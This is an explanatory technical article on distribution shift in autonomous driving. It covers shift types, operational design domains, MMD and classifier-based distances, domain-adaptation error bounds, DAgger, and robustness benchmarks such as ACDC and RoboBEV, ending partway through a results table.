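# Distribution shift in autonomous driving: how it is measured, recognised and adapted to

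## What a driving system learns from, and how the road can differ

An autonomous vehicle, or self-driving car, is a road vehicle whose hardware and software steer, brake, accelerate and watch traffic in place of a human driver. Much of that software is built with machine learning. Engineers fit a model to a large collection of recorded or simulated drives instead of writing rules for what a pedestrian looks like at forty metres in drizzle. The model can perform very well on roads that resemble its examples and much worse on other roads. Distribution shift is the difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it receives in use. Inputs that resemble the training data are called in-distribution, while those that differ from it in a way that may matter for the task are called out-of-distribution, or OOD.

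Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, observe that developers often assume their training, test and run-time data come from one distribution. That assumption fails when a car trained only on daytime data drives at night.

### From sensors to steering

The work of driving divides into perception, prediction and planning. Perception turns camera images, radar returns and laser scans from a lidar sensor into a description of the scene, including features such as lane edges and cyclists. Prediction estimates where other road users will be over the next few seconds. Planning picks a path and speed for the car, and a low-level controller converts these into steering, throttle and brake commands.

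A modular system has a separate component for each job, and each passes its finished results to the next: first boxes around objects, then predicted trajectories, then a plan. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, a survey of more than 270 papers, credit this design with being easy to interpret and debug. But they also note that engineers tune each component for its own target (a detector for detection accuracy, a planner for safety and comfort), and that errors compound from one component to the next. For example, if the detector misses a cyclist in fog, a planner that receives only boxes has no information about the cyclist.

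An end-to-end system maps raw sensor data to a plan, and training adjusts all of its layers together to improve the driving. The idea goes back to ALVINN, a small neural network that in 1988 computed steering from camera and laser range finder data. Several recent systems are trained jointly in this way but keep perception and prediction as intermediate outputs that engineers can inspect. In a system without such outputs, an unfamiliar image can change the steering without producing an incorrect bounding box or predicted trajectory that an engineer could find.

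### How the systems learn, and how researchers test them

In imitation learning, a system learns to drive by copying an expert, usually a human driver. The simplest version, behaviour cloning, trains a policy $\pi_\theta$, a function with parameters $\theta$ that maps situations to actions. It takes pairs of a situation $s$ and the expert's action $a$, and adjusts $\theta$ to reduce the average error $\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\,\ell(\pi_\theta(s), a)$, where $\ell$ measures the distance between the policy's action and the expert's. The average covers only situations the expert encountered.

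In reinforcement learning, the policy learns by trial and error instead of from an expert. It acts, a reward function scores the result (progress made, collisions avoided), and training adjusts the policy to raise the score. This takes far more data than imitation does, and an environment where dangerous actions do no harm, so almost all the driving work that Chen and colleagues reviewed took place in simulation. A policy trained in simulation faces a distribution shift when it first drives on a real road.

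A rule-based planner follows rules written by engineers and involves no learning. One example is the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula common in traffic simulators that sets a vehicle's acceleration from its own speed, the speed of the vehicle in front and a desired gap. The formula does not change between day and night, but its inputs still come from learned perception, and rules cover only the situations that engineers anticipated.

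Behaviour cloning has a further weakness, which the survey discusses as causal confusion. When a car waits at a red light, its speed is zero and the expert's action is "brake" for many frames in a row, so the model can fit the data about equally well with "brake at a red light" or "brake when stationary". The two rules lead to different actions only when the light turns green. High accuracy on familiar data does not show which rule a model has learned, and a shift can break the correlation that a shortcut such as "brake when stationary" depends on.

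Testing comes in two forms. Open-loop evaluation runs the system on a recorded drive and measures how far its plan lies from what the human driver did. This takes few resources and uses real sensor data, but it penalises a late merge when the human merged early, even if both were fine. It also doesn't show the consequences of mistakes, because the recorded car stays on the human's path however bad the plan is. In closed-loop evaluation, the plan moves the car, on a road or in a simulator, so a steering error changes what the camera records next. Chen and colleagues conclude that good open-loop results are not conclusive evidence of better closed-loop driving. Closed-loop simulation has its own gap, because simulated streets differ from real ones.

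### Kinds of shift

In an appearance shift, the scene looks different but the right action stays the same. The standard example is a perception model trained on daytime images and then used at night, when the road is darker but bends in the same places.

In a semantic shift, the scene contains something absent from the training data, such as an unfamiliar traffic sign. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) distinguishes this from a change of appearance by how much of the sensor data is affected. A new object usually occupies part of an otherwise ordinary image, whereas a change of appearance affects the whole image but leaves its content familiar. A monitor that checks only whole-image statistics could therefore detect the change in light at dusk but miss a new object, such as a sofa on the motorway.

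A geographic shift changes several things at once. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a car designed for American roads but imported to the United Kingdom, where the vehicles, the weather and even the road layout differ from what its designers expected. Researchers imitate such shifts by leaving some places out of the training data. *Forecasting the Past* (2026), a study of shift detection in trajectory prediction, uses a dataset whose test portion adds two cities absent from training, Ann Arbor and Tel Aviv, along with rain, sleet and snow.

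Behavioural shift is a change in how road users move, for example when drivers cut in with gaps that never appeared in the training drives. *Forecasting the Past* creates it by removing certain manoeuvres from the training data and testing on them. Strictly, this is a semantic shift, but it deserves its own name because a single image may show only ordinary cars, even when their motion is new.

A sensor fault makes the car's record of the world wrong even though the world hasn't changed. For example, a camera may produce blurred images, or start to vibrate as its mounting degrades. Hodge and colleagues add a software example, in which a module designed for temperatures in Celsius receives them in Fahrenheit. A smeared lens can produce images similar to those taken in fog, but unlike fog, the smear stays until someone cleans the lens.

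State-distribution drift can occur without any outside change. If a cloned policy steers slightly too far to the right, the next image shows the lane from an angle that the careful human drivers never produced. The policy's next action is then a little worse, and the errors build up. A common remedy is DAgger (dataset aggregation), in which researchers let the policy drive, have an expert label the situations it encountered, retrain it on the enlarged dataset, and repeat. The drawback is that an expert must be available throughout.

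The literature uses "covariate shift" in two senses. Hodge and colleagues use it for changed inputs with unchanged labels, as when a model trained on daytime data runs at night, while Chen and colleagues use it for the drift that a policy's own errors cause. A method described as handling covariate shift may therefore address only the second problem and not help in fog.

Real conditions also fit more than one category. Snow changes both how a road looks and how well tyres grip it. Even fog is purely an appearance shift only for steering. The right path round a parked van is the same as in sunshine, but the right speed is lower because the car's sensors have a shorter range.

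Some kinds of shift reduce driving performance more than others. Mallak and Maalouf (2026), in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, varied scene, season, weather, time of day and the mix of road users separately, in a closed-loop simulator that reprojects real recordings. Going from rural to urban roads and going from day to night each reduced performance by about 31%. Swapping the other road users, such as replacing cars with animals, reduced it by about 10%, and moderate rain by about 7%. The effects did not simply add up when changes were combined. Some pairs partly offset each other, while changing both season and time of day was especially harmful. The study tested compact research policies, so the ranking may not hold for a commercial system with lidar and a map.

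*Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) concludes that even when a classifier can detect a shift in driving scenarios, individual performance metrics do not necessarily change by a similar amount. The study compares real road-test data from the same software version and finds that regions differ more than weeks do. A classifier that tried to guess which week a scenario came from was right 53.4% of the time on average, only slightly better than a coin flip.

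### The operational design domain

Manufacturers specify an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which a driving system is supposed to work. The European Union's current definition, in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), covers restrictions of environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of particular traffic or road features. A glossary entry, *operational design domain*, gives the narrow example of fully access-controlled freeways in low-speed traffic and fair weather, with good lane markings and no construction work.

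A car can be within its ODD and still be out-of-distribution, because the ODD is a written specification, while the training distribution is whatever the data happened to contain. Hodge and colleagues show the difference with a traffic-sign detector for the European market. A Chinese sign lies outside the ODD, so the detector is not expected to read it. A rare European sign that appears in only a few training images lies inside the ODD, yet the model may never have learned it. The model can also get signs wrong despite adequate training data, because of how its developers set up the training.

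A drafting proposal for United Nations guidance, hosted by GlobalAutoRegs, covers the case where a new area of operation falls within a system's existing ODD. The ODD may not need to change, but the manufacturer would have to amend the safety case, the documented argument that the vehicle is safe, if traffic laws or road users' behaviour in the new area differ from those the system has been shown to handle.

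An ODD is useful only if the vehicle responds when it reaches the ODD's limits. Under guidance from the University of York, a vehicle should detect when the conditions no longer hold and then reach a safe state, either by handing control to a human or by coming to a minimal-risk stop. The European Commission's rules list fog among the disturbances that safe operation must take into account, and they allow responses ranging from a lower maximum speed to a minimal risk manoeuvre that brings the car to a safe halt. Driver-assistance systems have more latitude. Under the UN regulation on them, published on EUR-Lex, the system "may not be capable of recognizing certain environmental conditions", and the driver must remain in control throughout, a safeguard that a car with nobody at the wheel lacks.

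### Announced and unannounced shifts

Some shifts can be predicted. For example, an operator can read the forecast and switch the fleet to a model trained for snow. The system is then told when the shift starts and what kind it is, so the remaining problem is to prepare well for one known domain. A domain is a set of conditions that engineers treat as a single distribution, such as "clear day" or "night rain".

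An unannounced shift comes with no signal of when it starts, what kind it is or when it ends. Examples are fog on a valley road and salt that builds up on a lens over a week, with no sharp start. The system can use only its own inputs and outputs, and it has no correct answers to check the outputs against.

*A Concept for Efficient Scalability of Automated Driving* (2025) argues that in practice recognising a shift matters more than determining its exact nature. That seems right for deciding whether to slow down, but it is less convincing for choosing a remedy, since fog and a dirty lens require different responses.

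### Recognising, acting safely and adapting

*Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (Filos, Tigas and colleagues, 2020) separates three abilities, a division that organises much of the later work. Identifying a shift means signalling that current inputs lie outside the system's experience. Recovering from it means choosing a tolerably safe action without changing the model. Adapting means changing the model so that it performs better in the new conditions. Filos and colleagues stress that detecting a shift is not enough for recovery, because a car has to commit to some action at every moment. They score the three abilities separately in a simulated benchmark, measuring how well the model's uncertainty tracks its driving infractions, how often it completes manoeuvres in novel scenes, and how efficiently it improves once an expert gives feedback.

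Suppose a car drives at 50 km/h from a dry street into fog by a river. A lorry has stopped in the lane 40 metres ahead. The car's perception system would have detected the lorry at 80 metres in clear air, but in this fog it detects it only at 10 metres, too late to stop.

The car may recognise the fog and start adapting to it, and still crash. Its monitor raises a flag within half a second, and an adaptation routine starts to retune the perception model to low contrast, which will take perhaps ten seconds. But the flag is not connected to the planner, so the car does not slow down. At 50 km/h it covers about 14 metres each second and reaches the lorry in under three seconds.

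Suppose the same car has a different planner, which keeps its speed low enough to stop within the stretch of road that perception confirms as clear. The car slows as that stretch shrinks, without needing an alarm. An adaptation routine that updates on every frame needs no alarm either. The car stops behind the lorry, provided perception does not mistake fog for empty road, but the system has still failed to recognise the shift. If the ODD excludes dense fog, the car is now operating outside it, yet no minimal risk manoeuvre begins and the operator keeps sending other cars down the same road.

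The car may also recognise the fog, slow down and park in a lay-by, but then fail to adapt. In the mild case, the retuning achieves nothing, and the passengers have to wait for the weather to clear every time there is fog. In the worse case, the retuning suits the fog but makes the perception model worse in all other conditions. Once the fog clears, the car sets off with a model that is worse on dry streets than it was before the retuning, and no signal prompts the routine to undo the change.

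## How a shift is defined and measured

A joint distribution $p(x, y)$ gives the probability that an input $x$, such as a camera frame, occurs together with a correct answer $y$, such as "pedestrian ahead" or a steering angle. The training data comes from a source distribution $p_S$, and the car encounters a target distribution $p_T$ in use. A distribution shift is any difference between the two, $p_S(x,y) \neq p_T(x,y)$. By this definition, every drive involves a shift, since no two drives have exactly the same traffic and light. Engineers therefore also need to know which part of the distribution changed, by how much, and how much worse the car drives as a result.

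### Which part of the distribution changes

The rules of probability split the joint distribution in two ways:

$$p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x) = p(y)\,p(x \mid y).$$

Covariate shift, in the first of the two senses given earlier, occurs when the mix of inputs, $p(x)$, changes but the correct answer for a given input, $p(y \mid x)$, stays the same. Nightfall causes this kind of shift.

In label shift, the frequency of each label, $p(y)$, changes, but the appearance of objects with that label, $p(x \mid y)$, does not. After a football match there are far more pedestrians near the stadium, but they look the same as pedestrians elsewhere. Suppose a blurred upright shape is ten times as likely to come from a pedestrian as from a post. By Bayes' rule, the shape has a 9% chance of being a pedestrian where one object in 100 is a pedestrian, and a 71% chance where one in five is. A detector that still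 assumes the lower frequency will miss people where they are most common. The change in $p(y)$ also changes $p(y \mid x)$, so the categories of shift overlap.

Concept shift is a change in $p(y \mid x)$, the rule that links inputs to answers. At many American junctions, drivers may turn right on red after stopping, but at most European ones they may not, so two nearly identical images call for different actions. Tian (2024) calls this posterior drift in *Lecture 2*, a set of university slides, and gives it a separate term from covariate shift in an error bound. If only the rule changes, the images alone contain no sign of it, which matters when a shift is unannounced.

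A sofa on the motorway fits this scheme badly. The correct answer may not be on the model's list of labels at all.

### Distance between two sets of frames

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares two samples without using any labels. In the definition given by *Regularized $f$-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026), it is the largest difference in average value that any function from a restricted family can produce between distributions $P$ and $Q$. The family comes from a kernel $k(a,b)$, a formula that scores the similarity of two inputs. Nobody has to search through the functions, because the squared distance has a closed form, found in *A fast and effective kernel two-sample test for large-scale data* (2021):

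$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}[k(X,X')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(X,Y)] + \mathbb{E}[k(Y,Y')].$$

Here $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from $P$, and $Y$ and $Y'$ from $Q$. The result is the sum of the average similarities within each sample, minus twice the average similarity between the two samples.

Suppose two daytime frames have brightness 6 and 8 on a ten-point scale, and two dusk frames have 2 and 4. A common kernel is the Gaussian, $k(a,b) = \exp(-(a-b)^2 / 2\sigma^2)$, and a common rule sets $\sigma$ to the median distance between all pairs of frames, here 3. Frames two points apart then have a similarity of 0.80, frames four apart 0.41 and frames six apart 0.14. The similarity within each group is 0.80, and the four comparisons between day and dusk average 0.44. The squared distance between the two groups is therefore $0.80 + 0.80 - 2 \times 0.44 = 0.72$. Four frames are far too few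 for a reliable result. A proper test uses more frames, shuffles them between the two groups many times and checks whether the real grouping gives an unusually large value.

Brightness is a single number, but a camera frame contains millions. According to *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (2014), tests of this kind lose power in high dimensions, so they are less likely to detect a real difference. One workaround is to compute MMD on a few hundred features from a trained network, but the result then depends on what information those features preserve.

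The other approach is to train a classifier to tell source frames from target frames. If it succeeds, the two sets differ. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, convert the error of the best such classifier into a distance. For equal numbers of frames and an average error $e$, it is

$$\hat d = 2(1 - 2e).$$

Suppose the classifier sees 1,000 daytime frames and 1,000 dusk frames and mislabels 200 of the 2,000. Then $e = 0.10$ and the distance is 1.6, on a scale where guessing gives 0 and perfect separation gives 2. The classifier in the previous section identified the week of a road test with 53.4% accuracy, which corresponds to a distance of only about 0.14.

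The measured distance depends on the kind of classifier used, so a reported distance means little unless the classifier is also described. Suppose two source frames both have brightness 5, and two target frames have brightness 2 (a tunnel) and 8 (low sun). A classifier with a single brightness threshold can correctly label at most three of the four as source or target, which gives a distance of 1. With two thresholds it can label all four correctly, and the distance rises to 2. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) illustrates the same effect with intermingled data that a non-linear classifier can separate but a linear one cannot.

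### From distance to error

Ben-David and colleagues use this kind of distance to limit how badly a model $h$ can do in the target domain. Their bound covers two-way decisions, such as pedestrian or no pedestrian, and holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\hat d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(U_S,U_T) + 4\sqrt{\frac{2d\log(2m') + \log(2/\delta)}{m'}} + \lambda.$$

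- $\varepsilon_T(h)$ is the model's error rate in the target domain, and $\varepsilon_S(h)$ is its error rate in the source domain. Engineers can estimate the source error from labelled frames that they kept out of training.
- $\hat d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$ is the distance between unlabelled samples $U_S$ and $U_T$ of $m'$ frames each. The subscript restricts the classifiers to those that flag frames on which two models from the family $\mathcal{H}$ disagree. A difference between day and night that could never make two such models disagree adds nothing.
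- The square root allows for unlucky samples. It shrinks as $m'$ grows and rises with $d$, the VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that models in $\mathcal{H}$ can label in every possible way.
- $\lambda$ is the source error plus the target error of the one model in $\mathcal{H}$ that does best on both domains together.

Estimating $\lambda$ requires labels from the target domain, because counting mistakes on the new roads requires the correct answers there. With a source error of 5%, a distance of 0.3, a $\lambda$ of 0.02 and unlimited frames, the bound is $0.05 + 0.15 + 0.02$, or 22%. If the images stay the same but the correct action flips in the 30% of frames that show a red light, the source error and the distance do not change, while $\lambda$ rises to at least 0.30.

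Many adaptation methods train a network to produce features that look alike in both domains. This lowers the distance term but may raise $\lambda$. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) cites an experiment in which features trained this way had a much higher $\lambda$ than those of an ordinary pre-trained network. Label shift can cause this. Suppose 5% of rural frames and 40% of urban frames contain a pedestrian, and the features have exactly the same distribution in both places. A detector that relies only on those features reports a pedestrian equally often in both, so its rural and urban error rates must add up to at least 35 percentage points.

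The bound's numerical value is of little use for certifying a car. With 100,000 frames from each domain, $\delta = 0.05$ and a VC dimension of 1,000, which is tiny for a modern network, the square-root term alone is almost 2, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. Later versions of the bound in the 2020 survey extend the argument to continuous outputs such as a steering angle, but still contain a term like $\lambda$.

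### Why distance is not harm

A large distance between training and test conditions allows a large error but does not guarantee one. One policy that Mallak and Maalouf tested was trained only on rural roads on dry summer days. It completed 99.1% of its test drives on rural roads in winter snow, but only 60.6% on urban roads on a dry summer day. The study did not compute distances between these conditions, but a classifier would presumably separate snow from summer easily. Snow covers most of the frame, yet it left this policy's steering almost unaffected. For this reason, the navdream benchmark, described in a later section, separates appearance from geometry.

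Conversely, a small change can kill someone. An object 40 pixels square takes up less than 0.1% of a 1920 × 1080 frame, so a statistic computed over the whole image barely changes. Rare hazards also have little effect on averages across drives. If one drive in 10,000 encounters a fallen ladder that the model cannot detect, the average failure rate rises by at most 0.01 percentage points, but a fleet that makes 50,000 drives a day will encounter about five ladders daily. A bound on average error therefore offers little protection, because even a very low average can include every fatal case.

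These problems affect a proposal to hand over control once the data are too far from the training data. In *Evaluation of autonomous systems under data distribution shifts*, Sikar and Garcez (2024) brightened or darkened every pixel in recorded frames from a game-engine driving simulator by up to 120 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. They then compared a network's steering with a reference controller's. The network followed the reference at a shift of 40, was at its limit at 80 and had almost stopped steering at 120, so they treated shifts of up to 40 in either direction as safe.

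They also measured how far the pixel-intensity histograms of two frames overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1. The network would keep control as long as the current frame's overlap with a random training frame stayed above 0.40. If it did not, a human would take over. They derived limits for two other histogram distances in the same way, but preferred the overlap because it takes the least computation.

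In the 20 pairs of frames with printed values, the limit rejects every shift of 80, but in 14 pairs it also rejects one of the two supposedly safe shifts of 40. This is partly because the overlap between unaltered frames from the same track ranges from 0.61 to 0.92. A car that used this rule would often hand over control unnecessarily.

The toy example shows that engineers can find a workable limit by experiment when harm rises steadily with one measurable quantity, here brightness. It is not evidence that the same limit would work for fog or a child in a dull coat. A histogram ignores where pixels are in the frame. The test was also open-loop, so a steering error never changed the next image.

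### Measuring the loss of performance

The alternative is to measure the harm directly, by running the system in both conditions and comparing scores. If a policy completes 80% of its routes in clear weather and 60% in fog, the generalisation gap is 20 percentage points and the relative drop is $(80-60)/80$, or 25%. The two figures are easy to confuse, and neither measures how well the policy drives. A policy that falls from 40% to 36% has a relative drop of only 10%, but it completes half as many routes in fog as one that falls from 90% to 72%, a relative drop of 20%.

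Such a comparison is meaningful only if the two sets of routes match. If the clear-weather routes are motorways and the foggy ones are city streets, the gap reflects differences in traffic as well as fog. Running each route twice, with the same traffic and starting conditions, and changing only the factor under study avoids this problem. Each route then serves as its own control, so a few unusually hard routes cannot distort the gap. Fail2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark described in a later section, pairs its routes this way.

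For adaptation, the natural measure is the recovery rate, the share of the lost performance that adaptation wins back:

$$R = \frac{A_{\text{adapted}} - A_{\text{shifted}}}{A_{\text{familiar}} - A_{\text{shifted}}}.$$

$A_{\text{familiar}}$ is the score in familiar conditions, $A_{\text{shifted}}$ is the score after the shift without adaptation, and $A_{\text{adapted}}$ is the score after the shift with adaptation. If a detector scores 80 in clear air, 50 in fog and 65 in fog after adapting, the recovery rate is 50%. If adaptation lowers the score in fog to 45, the rate is about −17%. The rate becomes unreliable when the gap between the familiar and shifted scores is small. If the gap is two points, for example, a one-point gain by chance counts as 50% recovery. The rate also doesn't measure how the adapted model performs once the fog clears, so a careful experiment tests it again in the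 original conditions.

### What a single score hides

Mallak and Maalouf argue that a single out-of-distribution score hides which conditions break a policy. They describe driving conditions with five factors, each with a few set values: scene (rural or urban), season (any of the four), weather (dry, rain or snow), time (day or night) and other road users (cars or animals). They test policies in environments that differ from the training conditions in one, two or three of these factors. Each test drive in their simulator, VISTA, lasts at most 200 steps, or just under seven seconds, and counts as a success if the car reaches the end without a failure such as leaving the road. They run each configuration for 100 drives in the training environment and 100 in the changed one.

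The policies turn a camera image into steering and throttle. One is a convolutional network (CNN), which scans the image with small filters. Another is a vision transformer (ViT), which cuts the image into patches and relates them to one another. Three more each place a small transformer on top of a large image encoder (DINO, CLIP or BLIP-2) that other researchers had trained on general image collections. All five in the table learned from 14 recorded drives on rural roads on dry summer days.

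| Policy | One factor changed | Two factors changed | Three factors changed | Mean over all changed environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 40.9% | 40.7% | 39.2% | 40.4% |
| ViT | 63.3% | 56.3% | 49.4% | 57.2% |
| DINO + ViT | 86.2% | 81.9% | 85.3% | 84.0% |
| CLIP + ViT | 86.9% | 84.8% | 89.2% | 86.4% |
| BLIP-2 + ViT | 89.0% | 87.6% | 89.8% | 88.5% |

General image features help a great deal, but they make each decision slower. The plain ViT takes about 17 milliseconds per decision, while the BLIP-2 version takes about 2.4 seconds. A car at 50 km/h travels about 33 metres in that time. Giving the plain ViT the last 16 frames instead of one lowered its mean to 49.2%.

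The mix of environments differs from column to column, and a single hard one can lower an average by several points, so the last row doesn't show that three changes are easier than two. The BLIP-2 average for three changes covers only three environments. Its average for one change covers five, four of which lie between 92% and 98%, while urban daytime is at 60.6%.

Moving from country to town and from day to night at once reduces performance by 29% on average, slightly less than the 31% drop from either change alone. Mallak and Maalouf suggest that street lighting may restore some of the edges that darkness removes. Going from spring to summer and from day to night at once reduces performance by 81%. Moving from night to day reduces it by 67%, more than twice the drop from day to night.

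The clearest case for separate scores comes from two ViT policies, one trained on five summer drives and the other on five drives in winter snow. Their average success rates across all changed environments are almost equal, at 52.4% for the summer policy and 50.9% for the snow policy. But when only one factor changes, the summer policy succeeds 65.5% of the time and the snow policy 98.0%. An engineer who saw only the averages would slightly prefer the summer policy, which would be the wrong choice for a car that mostly meets one change at a time.

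One of the study's headline results is a gain of 11.8 points from using 14 training drives instead of five, but the five drives took place in spring and the 14 in summer. When both sets come from summer, the gain is 4.8 points. Mallak and Maalouf hold routes and random seeds fixed when they compare models, so their ranking of models is more trustworthy than their ranking of conditions, where the roads may differ. They acknowledge that the study relies on simulation and that its categories are coarse.

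### When the car's own errors cause the shift

A fixed pair of distributions $p_S$ and $p_T$ cannot describe state-distribution drift, because the situations a car meets depend on its own policy. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how much this drift can harm behaviour cloning.

Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that the cloned policy chooses a different action from the expert, in the situations the expert encountered. Let $T$ be the number of decisions in a drive, and let each wrong decision cost at most 1. Until its first mistake the car is still in situations that the expert also reached, so the chance that the first mistake comes at step $t$ is at most about $\varepsilon$. After it, the car may be somewhere the training data never covered. In the worst case all $T - t + 1$ decisions from that point on are wrong. If mistakes are equally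 likely at every step, the expected cost is at most

$$\varepsilon\,(T + (T-1) + \dots + 1) = \varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}.$$

Mistakes may also cluster near the start of a drive, where they do the most damage, and the general bound allows for that. The bound is $J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$, where $J$ is the total cost of a drive, $\pi$ is the cloned policy and $\pi^*$ is the expert. Doubling the length of the drive can quadruple the extra cost.

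The worst case that the bound describes is plausible. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which a model predicts each item in a sequence from its own previous output. One mistake makes the following outputs wrong until a second mistake corrects them. The table applies this example to a policy that makes ten decisions a second and errs once in 1,000 decisions.

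| Length of drive | Decisions $T$ | Mistakes if errors did not spread, $T\varepsilon$ | Mistakes in Kääriäinen's example | Cloning bound, $T^2\varepsilon$ | Bound with quick recovery, $uT\varepsilon$ for $u=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 100 | 0.1 | 4.7 | 10 | 0.5 |
| 20 seconds | 200 | 0.2 | 17.7 | 40 | 1 |
| 100 seconds | 1,000 | 1 | 284 | 1,000 | 5 |

The last column shows what DAgger, which Ross and colleagues introduced, can achieve. After enough rounds of driving, labelling and retraining, the data include the situations that the policy's own mistakes lead to. The error rate that counts is now the one on the policy's own drives, and the bound becomes

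$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon_N + O(1).$$

Here $\varepsilon_N$ is the error of the best single policy over the drives from all $N$ rounds, and $O(1)$ is a term that does not grow with $T$. The factor $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If an expert could steer back to the lane centre within five steps, $u$ is about 5, and the cost grows in proportion to the length of the drive rather than to its square.

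The improvement requires the number of rounds to grow roughly in line with $uT$, and the proof assumes a strongly convex loss function, which deep networks generally do not have. The table assumes the same error rate for both methods, but $\varepsilon_N$ may well be higher than $\varepsilon$, since recovering from a skid is harder to learn than following a lane. If one wrong action can make recovery impossible, for example by putting the car in a ditch, $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the growth is quadratic again.

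Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in a racing game where the kart could fall off the track. Each round added one lap of data, about 1,000 labelled images. With the cloned policy, the kart did not fall less often as the human expert supplied more laps, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained no recoveries. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after 15.

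## Perception benchmarks for weather, light, sensor faults and unknown objects

Perception models do not steer, so researchers can test them on a fixed set of frames without state-distribution drift. Labelled frames that contain the shift are hard to obtain. Some teams record real bad weather, while others digitally alter clear recordings or render whole scenes in a simulator. Tests for unknown objects use real hazards or objects pasted into photographs.

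### Real fog, night, rain and snow

Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) collected the 4,006 images in *ACDC* on Swiss roads: 1,000 each in fog, rain and snow, and 1,006 at night. They also drove every route in clear daylight and used GPS to match each adverse-condition image with a normal view of almost the same scene.

ACDC tests semantic segmentation, in which a model assigns every pixel a class such as road, car or person. Scoring requires correct labels, but in fog or darkness even a human cannot tell what some pixels show. The annotators first labelled what they could see in the adverse image, then used the matched normal view and the surrounding video to fill in the rest. This took 3.3 hours per image. A separate mask marks the pixels whose label changed in the second pass, so researchers can also test whether a model reports low confidence where a human could not see.

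The usual score is mean intersection over union (mIoU). The intersection over union for a class is the number of pixels that both the model and the annotators assigned to that class, divided by the number that either assigned to it. If a pedestrian covers 1,000 pixels and the model marks 1,000 pixels as pedestrian, 600 of them correctly, the result is 600/1,400, or 43%. The mIoU is the average over all classes, of which ACDC has 19.

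The network HRNet, trained on daytime street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset, scores 80.4% on Cityscapes but only 35.3% on ACDC. Its ACDC score is highest in rain (44.8%) and lowest at night (20.6%). All five Cityscapes-trained networks in the comparison did worst at night. When Sakaridis and colleagues trained HRNet on ACDC's own labelled images, it reached 75.0% on ACDC. Most of the information was evidently still in the images, but the network had not been trained to use it. Training on both datasets together gave 81.2% on Cityscapes and 74.8% on ACDC, so adding bad-weather images did not make the network worse in good weather.

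Training on night images also transfers better than training on fog images. A network trained only on ACDC's night images scored 58.5% in fog, while the same design trained only on fog scored 40.7% at night. Small objects were hardest to recognise in fog. The fog-trained network scored 53.5% on people in fog, while the snow-trained network scored 78.2% on people in snow.

HRNet's drop from 80.4% to 35.3% reflects changes in camera and country as well as weather. It also overstates the loss on an average wet day, because Sakaridis and colleagues kept only footage with intense weather. But they excluded combinations such as fog at night, which may be worse. The scores date from 2021, and the comparison did not include large pre-trained encoders such as DINO and CLIP, which greatly improved the driving policies that Mallak and Maalouf tested.

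### Computed corruptions of camera images

Labelling ACDC took about 13,000 hours, at 3.3 hours per image. Altering existing images takes far less time because the original labels remain valid. In *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2024) built the RoboBEV suite this way from nuScenes, a dataset of real drives recorded with six cameras and a lidar. They tested 33 models, most of which combine the camera images into a single overhead map of the surroundings.

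RoboBEV applies eight corruptions: brightness, darkness, fog, snow, motion blur, reduced colour depth, camera crash and lost frames. Each has three severity levels (easy, moderate and hard). A camera crash removes two, four or five of the six cameras. The lost-frame corruption drops frames with a probability of 2/6, 4/6 or 5/6, and darkness scales the image by 0.5, 0.4 or 0.3. The levels have no common unit, so hard fog is not necessarily as severe as hard darkness, and neither corresponds to a stated visibility in metres.

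Two formulas summarise the results. Both use the nuScenes detection score (NDS), which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the detection of objects with errors in their position, size, orientation, speed and attributes. For corruption $i$ at severity level $l$, the corruption error (CE) and the resilience rate (RR) are

$$\mathrm{CE}_i = \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{3}\left(1-\mathrm{NDS}_{i,l}\right)}{\sum_{l=1}^{3}\left(1-\mathrm{NDS}^{\text{baseline}}_{i,l}\right)}, \qquad \mathrm{RR}_i = \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{3}\mathrm{NDS}_{i,l}}{3\,\mathrm{NDS}_{\text{clean}}}.$$

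The corruption error divides a model's shortfall from a perfect score of 1 by that of a fixed baseline model, here DETR3D, so lower is better. The resilience rate is the share of its clean score that a model keeps under corruption. Suppose a model scores 0.50 on clean images and 0.45, 0.35 and 0.25 at the three levels of snow. Its resilience rate is 1.05/1.50, or 70%. If the baseline scores 0.40, 0.30 and 0.20 in the same snow, the model's corruption error is 1.95/2.10, or 93%. The mean corruption error (mCE) and mean resilience rate (mRR) are averages over all eight corruptions.

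The two measures can rank models differently. The last column of the table gives the average score under corruption, which is the clean score multiplied by the mean resilience rate.

| Model | Clean NDS | mCE | mRR | Average NDS under corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D (baseline) | 0.422 | 100.0% | 70.8% | 0.299 |
| BEVFormer (base) | 0.517 | 98.0% | 60.4% | 0.313 |
| Sparse4D | 0.544 | 100.0% | 55.0% | 0.299 |
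| SOLOFusion (fusion) | 0.538 | 92.9% | 64.5% | 0.347 |
| BEVerse (swin-t) | 0.467 | 110.7% | 48.6% | 0.227 |

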